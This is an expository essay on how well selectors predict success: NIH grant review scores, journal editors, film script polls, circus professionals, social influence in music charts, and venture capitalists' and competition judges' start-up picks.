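The best data on outcomes come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. NIH converts its panels' scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best, and for decades it mostly funded proposals in that order, as far as its budget allowed.

In a 2015 paper (reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*), Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed 137,215 NIH project grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, and the citations those publications had received by 2013. Among grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 19.6% fewer citations.

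A panel could make such predictions by reading only the applicants' CVs, since people with highly cited work tend to produce more of it. Li and Agha therefore compared applicants with similar publication records, which reduced the figure to 15.2%. Controlling for career stage, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity as well barely changed it, leaving 14.8%. Scores predicted the rarest successes best. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year. It was also associated with 14% fewer patents.

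Panels may not need a full proposal to learn what they can't learn from a CV. *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (Research on Research Institute, 2025) describes a field experiment that the Dutch Research Council ran in a competition for early-career awards of €800,000. Half the panellists saw a CV and the full proposal, and the others saw a CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text had no detectable effect on how they ranked the proposals.

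A year after Li and Agha's paper, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variance in citations. When one grant was drawn from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

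Both findings can hold because Li and Agha describe averages, while Fang and colleagues describe individual grants. In the top fifth, each percentile point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations. One standard deviation of score in this group is about 5.6 points, which corresponds to about 54 citations, or nearly a fifth of the average of 291 per grant in the full dataset. But among grants with the same score, citations had a standard deviation of about 600. Dividing 54 by 600 gives a correlation of 0.09, and squaring that shows that scores explained roughly 1% of the variation in citations. Dropping the worse-scored grants also weakened the correlation by narrowing the range of scores.

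A correlation of 0.09 is more useful to a funder than to an applicant. If NIH could fund only half of the proposals in the top fifth, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would gain nearly 50 citations per grant, assuming the slope reflects reviewers' insight. Over thousands of grants, that is a real benefit. But an applicant who just misses the cut has almost no reason to believe that the project is worse than the one funded instead.

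Some of the slope may reflect changes over time rather than reviewers' insight. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so newer grants could have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha largely avoid this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

The two papers also agree more than their titles suggest about the very best proposals. Li and Agha found that the relationship between scores and outcomes was steepest there, and Fang and colleagues found that grants with a percentile of 2 or better had significantly more citations than all those with worse scores. Between percentiles 3 and 20, Fang and colleagues found no significant differences from one percentile to the next. This is weaker evidence against a relationship in that range than it seems, because with about 5,000 grants at each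 percentile, a steady slope of 9.6 citations per point would usually be too small to detect between adjacent percentiles.

NIH now makes many of its decisions in this uninformative range. DrugMonkey, a scientist who has served on NIH panels, reports in the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) that success rates fell from about 20% to about 13% in fiscal 2025. NIH had funded virtually every application down to around the 9th percentile, but that cutoff moved to around the 4th.

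### Citations as a criterion, and the wider evidence

Both sides of this dispute rely on citation counts, although NIH's purpose is to improve health. Papers receive more citations when they have more co-authors, appear in more prestigious journals or report positive results. Gallo and Glisson quote two critics, Lindner and Nakamura, who argue that citation counts cannot test peer review at all, partly because exaggerated or invalid results often receive more citations than sound ones.

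If citations are too flawed to show that reviewers fail, they can't show that reviewers succeed either. Li and Agha's patent result helps a little because it measures a different kind of outcome, but linking a grant to a treatment is extremely hard. Gallo and Glisson cite an estimate that five patented therapies drew on more than 100,000 papers and nearly 20,000 NIH grants.

Gallo and Glisson reviewed 48 studies that compared funding decisions or scores with some external measure of quality. Only a quarter used more than one measure. Of the 34 studies that included unfunded applicants or projects, 91% found at least some predictive validity, compared with 71% of the 14 that covered only funded work.

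The 91% is less impressive than it sounds because funding itself helps people succeed. Among applicants for NIH career awards who had received similar scores, 56% of those who got the award later won more NIH funding, against 43% of those who didn't. Because the scores were similar, the reviewers' judgment can't explain the gap. The award itself may have helped, or the unsuccessful applicants may have stopped applying. Anyone who simply compared winners with losers would have wrongly attributed the difference to the panel's judgment.

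The effects across the 48 studies were mostly small, and in several studies they disappeared when the researchers left out the worse-scored proposals. Gallo and Glisson conclude that reviewers can separate poor proposals from better ones but not necessarily good from great. Li and Agha found that scores didn't help screen out little-cited work once CVs were taken into account. The two findings are compatible because Li and Agha studied only funded grants, and the panels had already removed the worst proposals.

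Many funded projects fail even after competent screening. In one programme of 227 biomedical grants of about $1 million each, a third led to no publications. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, the unproductive projects had a median score of 1.9 and the productive ones 1.7.

### Reviewers who know the topic

Most validity studies have only a panel's collective score, so they can't show whether some members predicted better than others. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) uses the individual scores that reviewers gave before their committee met. It analyses 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, from 2012 to 2018.

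Franzoni and colleagues used a language model to measure how closely each proposal's title and summary resembled the reviewer's own publications. One endocrinologist had a similarity score of 0.93 for a proposal about treating pre-diabetes and 0.41 for one about neuronal activity. They called the closest quarter of the pairings of reviewer and proposal "expert". They then tracked the funded projects' publications, citations, citations adjusted for field and year, and attention in the media and policy documents for at least five years.

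Taken together, the reviewers' scores predicted almost nothing, but experts' scores did predict results. When an expert placed a proposal one fifth lower in the ranking, the project later had 63% fewer citations and 20% fewer publications. Non-experts' scores had no significant relationship with any of the four outcomes. When expertise is treated as a matter of degree, the scores of reviewers with average expertise also predict outcomes, though less strongly. Having published in *Science* or *Nature* gave reviewers somewhat more influence over funding but did not make their scores more predictive.

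Experts were also too enthusiastic. Franzoni and colleagues sorted proposals into fifths, once by each reviewer's score and once by their later results, and compared the two. Experts' low scores matched the results more closely than non-experts' low scores did, but their top scores matched less closely. This supports the idea that reviewers are better at recognising poor work than good work. Experts may overrate the importance of their own field, favour proposals that confirm what they already believe, or deliberately promote their area. Franzoni and colleagues found no sign that the enthusiasm came from a taste for novel, risky projects.

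The funded proposals that experts read had worse results on average, by all four measures, which may explain part of this pattern. If a topic tends to draw few citations, low forecasts about it will look accurate and high ones will look inflated, whoever makes them.

Other studies have found that experts are harsher. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) analysed 1,450 reviews of biomedical proposals and found that reviewers who rated themselves more expert gave worse scores. The study was designed to check an experiment by Boudreau and others, which hid the applicants' names and found the same thing. Gallo and colleagues favour the explanation that experts notice more flaws. But at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, experts gave slightly better scores than non-experts. Its reviewers sit on the committee that recommends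 what to fund, while Gallo and colleagues' reviewers worked alone and usually read one proposal, which gave them less opportunity to promote their field.

In the Norwegian data, Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers who also read the proposals in depth. They had expected the specialists to agree more. The gap between specialists and ordinary panel members works out smaller, at about 10%, because in-depth reading slightly reduces disagreement.

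Specialists' scores predicted results better in the Danish study, while specialists in the Norwegian study agreed with each other less. No study here measured both prediction and agreement in the same reviewers, and the two define expertise differently, but it is plausible that specialists both predict better and agree less. Reviewers outside the topic have to rely on things anyone can judge, such as the applicant's record and the clarity of the writing, which makes their scores more similar but not more accurate. One specialist may know that a method has failed elsewhere, and another may know that a rival group has nearly finished the same work. Their scores will differ, but both will reflect information that outsiders lack. A funder that chose reviewers for their agreement could therefore exclude the ones whose scores predict results.

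Experts don't receive proposals at random, so their advantage may come from the topics they get. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is the registration of an experiment to test this, with at least 490 reviews planned. Each reviewer must be competent to judge at least one proposal close to their own work and one further away. Reviewers are randomly assigned one of the two kinds, then predict the project's results. The trial was due to run until mid-March 2026, according to *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026), and its results do not appear to be public yet.

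### Broad categories and lotteries

If scores can't distinguish good proposals from great ones, a funder could rank proposals less finely. NIH proposed this in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (August 2026). Panels would still score proposals, but NIH would report only whether a proposal was in the top quarter, the second quarter or the undiscussed bottom half. Neither applicants nor the staff who recommend awards would see the score.

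The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that scores can distinguish the top of a group from the bottom even when they can't distinguish proposals with similar scores, and that hiding them would make it harder to see when officials override reviewers. The NIH data support the first point, since the few best percentiles do stand out and a top-quarter category would hide them. Some evidence also favours staff discretion. About 1% of the grants that Li and Agha studied had percentiles worse than 50, and these did better than their scores implied. But staff had picked out these rare exceptions individually, so they are weak evidence of how staff would choose among thousands of good proposals.

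The alternative is a partial lottery. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, and the funder draws lots among the rest, sometimes after funding a few outstanding ones directly. Fang and colleagues suggested this for the top 20% of NIH proposals. Reviewers would save time because they wouldn't have to rank proposals they can't tell apart. A draw also can't favour famous names or fashionable topics among the proposals that enter it. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* describes a version where the draw happens before anyone writes a proposal, so the losers don't have to write one.

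Choosing at random discards information. A draw covering the whole top fifth would lose nearly 50 citations per grant, according to the calculation from the NIH data, though funding the top few percentiles outright would probably avoid most of that loss. Reviewers would also still have to decide which proposals enter the draw, and two groups would disagree about proposals near that cutoff just as they now disagree about those near the funding line. Those disagreements would matter less, though, because a proposal that just gets in wins only a chance of a grant.

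Critics can also say that there are alternatives to panels besides lotteries, such as a formula based on researchers' past performance. *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty* (Sorzano and Pueche-Granados, 2026) shows that past performance gives meaningful but imperfect information about researchers' future output and impact. Such a formula would be cheap, but it would favour established researchers, which supporters of lotteries hope to avoid. *Funding Research Randomly* (2026), a philosophical comparison of peer review, pure lotteries and partial lotteries, finds trade-offs between the quality of the proposals chosen, cost, impartiality and fairness.

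Several funders have adopted partial randomisation anyway, and Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026) describes a new wave of them. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used it in "Experiment!", a programme for bold ideas that ran from 2013 until about 2020. According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, the programme received more than 5,000 applications and made 183 grants, a success rate below 4%. At that rate even skilled panels would pick largely different winners, as the two NeurIPS committees did with their top papers. The foundation also took part in a test in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals and a conventional panel judged the same ones. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025) reports that the two methods' choices only partly overlapped.

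The Novo Nordisk Foundation introduced a three-year partial lottery for schemes that make up about 10% of its project funding, hoping to reduce bias in its committees (The Scientist's *Q&A*).

There is still little evidence on how lottery-funded projects turn out. Lotteries could eventually let researchers compare funded and unfunded applicants who differ only by luck, which most validity studies cannot do. That comparison would show how much the money itself contributes to later success. To learn whether reviewers can rank good proposals, a funder would also have to record the reviewers' scores before the draw and check whether winners with better scores did better work.

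## How editors, publishers and producers select work

Editors, publishers and producers have more freedom to choose than grant panels do. A panel has to rank proposals, and the funder usually follows its ranking closely. A journal editor can overrule the referees without giving a reason, and a publisher can likewise turn down a novel that everyone in the office admired.

Editors and publishers also have to weigh things that a referee's report leaves out, such as whether their list has room for the manuscript. A publisher with two wartime memoirs already planned for the autumn may decline a third that is better than either. Editors also follow a house taste, a shared sense of what their journal or imprint is for. If a rejected book later sells well elsewhere, the editor may have misjudged it, or may have been right that it didn't belong on that list.

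### Journal editors

Most papers sent to leading journals never reach a referee. Editors at *Science* reject about 80% of submissions before peer review, and editors at *Science Advances* more than 70%, according to the University of Vermont, whose researchers helped to analyse more than 110,000 submissions from 2015 to 2020. A single editor usually makes this "desk rejection" quickly, after reading the title and abstract and skimming the rest. In *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, Nikolić (2026) argues that editors have the most discretion at this stage and are the least accountable for it, because they seldom record a reason that others could check. Nikolić adds that when several editors of one journal screened the same manuscripts, they agreed only modestly, mainly because they differed over vague criteria such as novelty.

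An author's institution seems to matter most at the editor's first screen. Papers from the most prestigious institutions had an acceptance rate of 11.6%, against 3.4% for the least prestigious. *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) found that such associations were generally stronger at the editor's screen than in peer review. Prestigious institutions may produce better papers, and the researchers had no measure of quality to rule that out. But papers from elite institutions also received more rejections after going to referees, which may mean that editors had let some weaker ones through.

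*What Do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2020) examined how well such judgments predict citations, using nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. It counted citations for rejected papers as well as published ones, which avoids much of the range restriction that weakens other studies. Referees' recommendations were strong predictors. Papers that every referee recommended for revision and resubmission averaged roughly ten times as many citations as papers that every referee called a definite reject.

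Editors mostly followed the referees, but they also knew something the reports didn't capture. When two papers had equally good reports and the editor invited a revision of only one, that one tended to be cited more. Publication in a leading journal could by itself have raised its citations. Card and DellaVigna tested for this by comparing editors at the same journal, because some invite more revisions than others, and a paper that reaches a lenient editor is more likely to be published without being any better. They attributed most of the citation gap to the editors' information about the papers.

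Citations may not be equally fair to all authors, however. Among papers with the same referee recommendations, those by authors with six or more recent publications in good journals received more than twice as many citations as those by authors with none. Either economists cite well-known authors too much, or referees hold them to a higher standard. Editors did little to offset this gap between recommendations and citations, in effect discounting prolific authors' extra citations by up to 80%.

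Card and DellaVigna asked specialists to compare pairs of papers on similar topics, only one of them by a prolific author, and to say how many citations each deserved relative to the other. The specialists did not think the prolific authors were over-cited, which suggests that referees and editors were favouring newcomers. But specialists know which authors are famous and which papers people cite, so reputation may have influenced both the citations and the specialists' answers. Citations can also understate the quality of an author's work. In related work on the same four journals, Card, DellaVigna and two colleagues found that papers by women received about 25% more citations than similar papers by men that referees had rated equally. If economists also cite women less than their work deserves, referees underrated those papers by more than 25%.

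Medical journals are a harder test of editors' judgment because they accept so few papers. In 2015 the sociologist Kyle Siler, with Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* about ten years earlier. The journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest, as Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports. On average, the editors and referees judged well. Papers that referees liked were cited more, and papers rejected without review were cited less than those rejected after it. But the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

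This result is weaker evidence against the editors than it seems. If the journals had drawn 62 of the published papers by lottery, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three, because they had room for so few. Editors also desk-rejected more than 700 of the 1,008 manuscripts, so we would expect most of the top 14 to be among them even if editors had rejected at random. The study does show that the editors were not especially good at spotting papers that would become highly cited. Fiona Godlee, then editor-in-chief of the *BMJ*, replied that they weren't trying to. An excellent biotechnology paper may be of little use to a journal for clinicians, and she feared what would happen if editors chased citations.

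### Scripts, theatre projects and circus acts

Film producers have to choose scripts before they know who will direct or star in the film, and each choice can cost tens of millions of dollars. In 2005 Franklin Leonard, then a junior film executive, anonymously polled 90 colleagues about their favourite unproduced scripts, as Harvard Magazine's *The Outsiders’ Insider* recounts. The poll became the Black List, an annual ranking by number of nominations. By 2024 about 1,500 scripts had appeared on it, according to McGirt (2024), in *Wanna make a movie?*

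*Judgment Aggregation in Creative Production* (Luo, Macher and Wahlen, 2021) compared scripts on the Black List, a poll of film executives, with unlisted scripts that were similar in observable respects. The listed scripts were substantially more likely to become released films, and those films earned more at the box office for a similar budget. Franklin Leonard, who founded the list, often puts the revenue advantage at 90%. The poll works even though executives apply no common criteria and can nominate only scripts they have read. A script that a powerful agent sends to everyone therefore has an advantage over a better one that few people have seen.

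The Black List may also create some of the success it predicts. *Does the Black List find talent or launch it?* (Follows) separates two claims, that the list picks out good scripts and that a place on it makes a writer's career. Producers read the list, so a script could get made because it was listed. Box-office revenue is better evidence of judgment than whether a script gets made, since few cinema-goers know which scripts were listed, although a studio may promote a film harder if its script was on the list.

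In *Wisdom or Madness?* (2016), Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda tested whether experts choose theatre projects differently from the public. They gave 30 experts the proposals for 120 projects that had sought money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and compared the experts' choices with what the crowd had funded. The two groups agreed significantly more often than chance. Most disagreements were over projects that the crowd had funded but the experts would have turned down. Those projects did no worse, commercially or critically, than the ones both groups liked.

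Mollick and Nanda conclude that crowds can rescue good projects that experts would wrongly reject. But they compared so few projects that they could easily have missed a moderate difference in outcomes. They also had no outcomes for projects that the experts liked but the crowd didn't fund, so they couldn't tell how many good projects the crowd rejected.

Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, avoided the problem of missing outcomes by showing every work to an audience. Circus professionals from 43 countries each watched videos of ten new acts from a pool of 100 and predicted what proportion of the public would like each act, share the video and go to see the show. The 339 professionals were 177 performers, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs. Another 150 people from outside the circus made the same forecasts. Berg then showed each of 13,248 members of the public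 one randomly chosen act, about 130 viewers per act. These viewers rated the act, could share the video, and could give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

Performers predicted the public's reactions to other people's acts better than managers did. Managers did no better than outsiders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, and did worse on one measure, according to INSEAD Knowledge. People who did both jobs ranked between performers and managers. Managers erred mainly by undervaluing novel acts, while performers overrated their own acts, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016).

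Berg proposes that performers are more open to unfamiliar ways of succeeding because they spend their time thinking up many different ideas, while managers compare new acts with what has worked before. People who become managers may differ from performers in other ways, so Berg also ran a laboratory experiment, which supported the explanation. The findings suggest that people whose only job is selecting work can become less able to recognize what makes new work succeed. They don't show that knowing a field makes people worse at judging it, since the performers were experts too.

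### When success is partly luck

Berg's viewers watched alone and didn't know what anyone else thought. Most audiences learn what others think from bestseller lists, download counts and queues, so a small early lead can grow.

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a music website to measure how much listeners' influence on one another affects which songs become popular. More than 14,000 people, most of them teenagers, visited the site, where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the other eight also saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. These eight groups started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between their download rankings came from chance and from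 visitors' influence on one another.

The eight worlds produced different charts. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs also became more dominant when visitors could see the counts, and both effects grew when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, because the songs that did best without social influence rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well. For the songs in between, almost any result was possible.

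This limits how well any judge can predict success. If quality is the only thing that makes a work's success similar from one world to another, the ratings of a judge who knows the exact quality of every work will have a correlation with success in a single world equal to the square root of the correlation between worlds. This is the attenuation formula again, with a perfectly reliable judge and the correlation between worlds as the reliability of the criterion. The table assumes bell-shaped scores.

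| Correlation of success between two worlds | A perfect judge's correlation with success | How often the better of two works is more successful | Share of the most successful tenth that the judge would put in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 86% | 69% |
| 0.49 | 0.7 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 32% |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 60% | 22% |

In the third row, a perfect judge would miss two-thirds of the biggest hits, and most of the judge's top choices would not be hits. Nobody could tell from the sales figures that the judge had made no mistakes. This matters more where a few hits bring in most of the money, as they do for investors in start-ups.

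A weak correlation between an editor's or producer's judgments and commercial success therefore doesn't by itself show whether their judgment is good or bad. The correlation between the same works' success in different worlds would show how strong a correlation to expect from good judgment, but it can't be measured for real books and films because each comes out only once. The music experiment can't provide an estimate for them, since real releases come with reviews, advertising and famous names, which could make success more or less predictable.

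Comparing two judges on the same works avoids much of the problem of luck, because the same luck affects both. The performers predicted the same audiences' reactions better than the circus managers did, so chance can't explain why the managers did worse.

Luck can also mislead the judges. Berg found that performers lost their advantage over managers if their own weak ideas had succeeded with audiences, presumably because they had learned the wrong lesson about what audiences like. An editor whose first bestseller was a fluke could likewise keep looking for similar books for years.

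### When selection causes success

Gatekeepers' predictions about which works will succeed also influence which ones do. A publisher that expects a novel to sell prints more copies, pays for advertising and sends the author on tour. It does none of this for a novel it expects to sell poorly, so sales will tend to confirm the forecast even if the two novels were equally good.

A journal's name can likewise get a paper cited more often. In 2010, Vincent Larivière and Yves Gingras compared 4,532 pairs of essentially identical papers published in different journals. The copy in the more prestigious journal received about twice as many citations on average.

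Making a work look popular can make it popular. In a later music experiment, Salganik and Watts inverted an established download chart for some visitors, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs moved towards their false positions because visitors downloaded what they thought others liked. But the very best songs recovered much of their popularity over time, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. A gatekeeper who promotes the wrong works can therefore make many of them succeed while leaving the audience less satisfied. This loss would not show up in the sales of the promoted works.

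Researchers can remove the effect of a journal's prestige by comparing papers published in the same journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) followed papers that one journal had rejected and another later published. These papers received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the second journal, which suggests that the first journal's editors had recognised a real weakness. The gap was wider for papers rejected by more prestigious journals. But in 2012 Vincent Calcagno and colleagues, using survey data on about 80,000 biology papers, found that papers previously rejected elsewhere were cited more than papers sent straight to the journal that published them. Revision may explain part of the conflict, since papers may improve after a first round of criticism.

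## How investors pick start-ups

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies in exchange for part-ownership. It has few facts to go on, because a start-up often has no sales, an unfinished product and founders who have never run a company. The average firm considers about 200 ventures and invests in four, according to a survey that Lyonnet and Stern (2025) cite. Even a successful start-up typically takes eight to twelve years to be sold or listed on a stock market, so investors choose many more companies before they learn how the first ones turned out.

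A few start-ups bring in much of the money that venture investors make. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined US start-ups that first received venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they accounted for about half of the total proceeds. The venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and had made more than $4 billion by 2005. A partner at another firm, Bessemer, reportedly refused to go near the garage where Google's two founders were working.

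### Why an investor can be wrong about most companies

Suppose two investors each put $1 million into each of 20 companies.

| | Return nothing | Modest successes | Big successes | Total returned on $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold investor | 13 | 6, returning $2 million each | 1, returning $40 million | $52 million |
| Careful investor | 4 | 16, returning $1.5 million each | 0 | $24 million |

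The bold investor was wrong about 13 of 20 companies and still made far more money. Replacing six of the failures with modest successes would have added only $12 million, while missing the one big success would have cost $40 million and left the portfolio with a loss.

Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure. If one start-up in a hundred becomes a big success, an adviser who always predicts failure is right 99% of the time but is no help in finding the success. An investor with three big successes in a hundred picks is wrong about the other 97, but has found successes at three times the average rate.

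Telling a skilled investor from a lucky one takes a long time. With 20 companies, a skilled investor whose picks each have a 3% chance of being a big success will have none 54% of the time. An investor with no skill, whose picks each have a 1% chance, will have at least one 18% of the time.

### Whether ratings predict success

Testing investors' judgment requires knowing what happened to the companies they turned down. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses such records from a small Chicago fund that considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021. The fund studied 366 companies in depth and invested in 114. The table shows how much venture funding the companies in the fund's home region, the US Midwest, had raised by March 2024.

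| The fund's decision | Raised at least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not study in depth | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Studied but declined | 61% | 15% | 5% |
| Invested | 88% | 32% | 13% |

The fund invested in neither of the groups in the first two rows, so its money can't explain the difference between them. Its money may explain some of the difference between the last two rows, although the fund's first investment in a company averaged only $110,000.

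Funding from other investors is an imperfect criterion because it partly measures whether investors agree, but it is related to returns. Among the fund's own investments, those that raised at least $10 million had a median value of three times what the fund had paid, while the rest had a median value equal to what it had paid.

The fund also scored the companies it studied on their team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding. The team score predicted whether a company would raise $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million. The product score predicted the larger amounts. Jang and Kaplan suggest that founders matter most at the start and the business matters more later. Alternatively, investors may share a taste for impressive founders. One fund's team score would then predict whether other funds would provide the first million, even if the founders' credentials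 had little to do with the company's prospects.

Once a firm has chosen its companies, its scores only weakly predict which will do best. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large and successful venture firm gave companies when the firm first invested. The correlation between score and return was 0.1. For a group of angel investors, who invest their own money, the correlation was below 0.1.

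These figures understate the investors' judgment because they cover only funded companies, whose scores span a narrower range than those of all deals (range restriction). If the firm had funded exactly the top 2% of deals by score, a correlation of 0.1 among funded companies would correspond to nearly 0.3 among all the deals it saw, assuming scores and returns each follow a bell curve. Like grant reviewers, investors seem able to recognise a promising group but not to rank its members.

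In both of these studies, the investors' decisions could affect the outcome. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) largely avoided this problem by studying a free mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Staff wrote a short, standardised summary of each new venture and sent it to more than 100 mentors on average, most of them experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Before meeting the founders, the mentors said whether they wanted to work with the venture. The founders never learned how many mentors had volunteered, and each venture started with two to four mentors however popular it was.

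Of the 652 ventures, 22.4% eventually earned regular revenue from their product. Ventures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so when mentors' interest was one standard deviation higher. That is a modest effect, and regular revenue is much easier to achieve than the big success an investor needs.

The mentors' interest predicted success in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web or business software. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), found the same split with 537 ventures and 251 experts. In the first group of sectors, the effect was strongest for ventures that were based on academic research or had a patent filing or similar protection, perhaps because their summaries contained more that the mentors could assess. A consumer app's success may depend more on how users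 influence one another, as with the songs on the music website.

Most of the predictive power came from mentors without experience in the venture's industry. Few mentors had experience in any given industry, so the specialists' combined opinion was noisier. Scott and colleagues don't conclude that expertise makes an individual mentor worse. So this result may not contradict the Danish grant data, where only reviewers close to the topic predicted well.

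They also describe a 2006 study of Canadian inventions by Åstebro and Elhedhli, in which inventions that experts rated more highly were more likely to reach the market and made more money. However, the inventors saw their ratings, and some may have given up because of a poor one, which would have made the experts look more accurate than they were.

### A business plan competition in Nigeria

The most discouraging results come from YouWiN!, a Nigerian government competition that attracted almost 24,000 applicants in 2011. Those who passed the first stage and a training course submitted business plans averaging 13,000 words. Twenty judges with local business expertise spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical plan and scored it out of 100. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone (2019) compared the scores with the results of a survey of more than 2,000 applicants three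 years later. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the prizes, which averaged almost $50,000, helped businesses grow.

The judges' scores did not predict survival, sales or profits in either group. Among winners, businesses with higher scores had slightly more employees, but they had also received larger grants. The relationship was no longer significant once McKenzie and Sansone adjusted for grant size.

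Simple models predicted survival somewhat better than the judges did. Among non-winners, about 59% still had a business, so predicting survival for all of them would be right about 59% of the time. The judges' scores were no more accurate. A short test of abstract reasoning and a model using a few characteristics that economists had chosen were each right 67% of the time. Machine learning methods with access to 566 variables were right 60% to 66% of the time.

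McKenzie and Sansone also looked for the top tenth of businesses, which matter most to an investor. The tenth that judges scored highest contained 13 to 16% of these top businesses, compared with 10% expected by chance. Most of the other methods found around 20%, and the best found a third. These figures are uncertain because each test included only about 21 top businesses.

Range restriction is again part of the explanation, because the judges rejected more than 2,000 plans before the semi-finals and the study includes only 199 of those applicants. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores among the non-winners still ranged from 2 to 73, and even the lowest-scored businesses did no worse than the others.

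Noise may be another part of the explanation. Twenty judges divided thousands of plans among themselves, so each score probably reflects one person's reading, whereas the MIT measure combined the opinions of about 100 people. An independent team re-scored 204 of the Nigerian plans and got almost the same average, but the averages could match even if every plan got a different score the second time.

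### Do investors make predictable mistakes?

Investors' low accuracy could mean that start-ups are unpredictable or that investors misuse the information they have. In 2022 Diag Davenport, then a doctoral student in behavioural science, tested these explanations with data on about 16,000 start-ups that had been through accelerators (short coaching programmes for new companies). According to LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, Davenport trained an algorithm on start-ups from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on those from 2014 to 2016.

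According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), about half of the venture capital investments Davenport studied had a lower predicted return than investors could easily have got elsewhere. Davenport put the cost of these bad investments at more than $900 million and suggested that investors rely too much on founders' backgrounds.

Lyonnet and Stern (2022), in *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI*, reached a similar conclusion using French government records of companies with and without venture funding. Investors backed some companies whose poor performance an algorithm could predict, and passed over others whose success it could predict. Lyonnet and Stern attribute this to stereotypes. In their data, investors gave too much weight to founders being male, having attended an elite school and being based in Paris, traits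 that are more common among the most successful founders.

A stereotype can be based on a real difference and still mislead. Suppose one founder in a hundred is a star, and 30% of stars but only 15% of other founders went to an elite school. A founder from an elite school then has a 2% chance of being a star, compared with 1% for founders overall. An investor who pictures a typical star as an elite graduate will treat this weak clue as a strong one, and may pass over a founder from elsewhere with a better product.

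Jang and Kaplan object that neither study has enough information about the investors' actual choices. Davenport used PitchBook, a commercial database that shows current information about companies, so the algorithm may have used information that investors could not have had at the time. Lyonnet and Stern don't know which companies the investors considered, and a promising company that investors "passed over" may never have asked them for money.

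Funded companies may also differ from unfunded ones in ways that no database records. An investor might turn down a company with excellent figures because its founders are quarrelling, or because it will make steady profits but never become a big success. Venture-backed companies have more extreme outcomes. Kerr and colleagues found that 75% of a group funded between 1986 and 1997 had closed by 2007, compared with 66% of similar companies without venture funding. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed more than three and a half times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the surviving companies without venture funding employed only two-thirds as many as theirs had. The funding itself may have caused some of this growth, so an unfunded company's record doesn't show what an investor would have earned from it.

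Many investors say they learn the most important things by meeting the founders. In Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, Davenport calls this overconfidence and argues that investors with good returns cannot tell how much better they could have done. The Chicago fund's records partly support Davenport, since its team scores did not predict the larger successes. Neither of Jang and Kaplan's objections applies to these records, because the fund recorded its scores at the time and listed every company it considered. The claim that investors overrate founders is therefore better supported than the claim that half of their investments are predictably bad.

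### Skill or early luck

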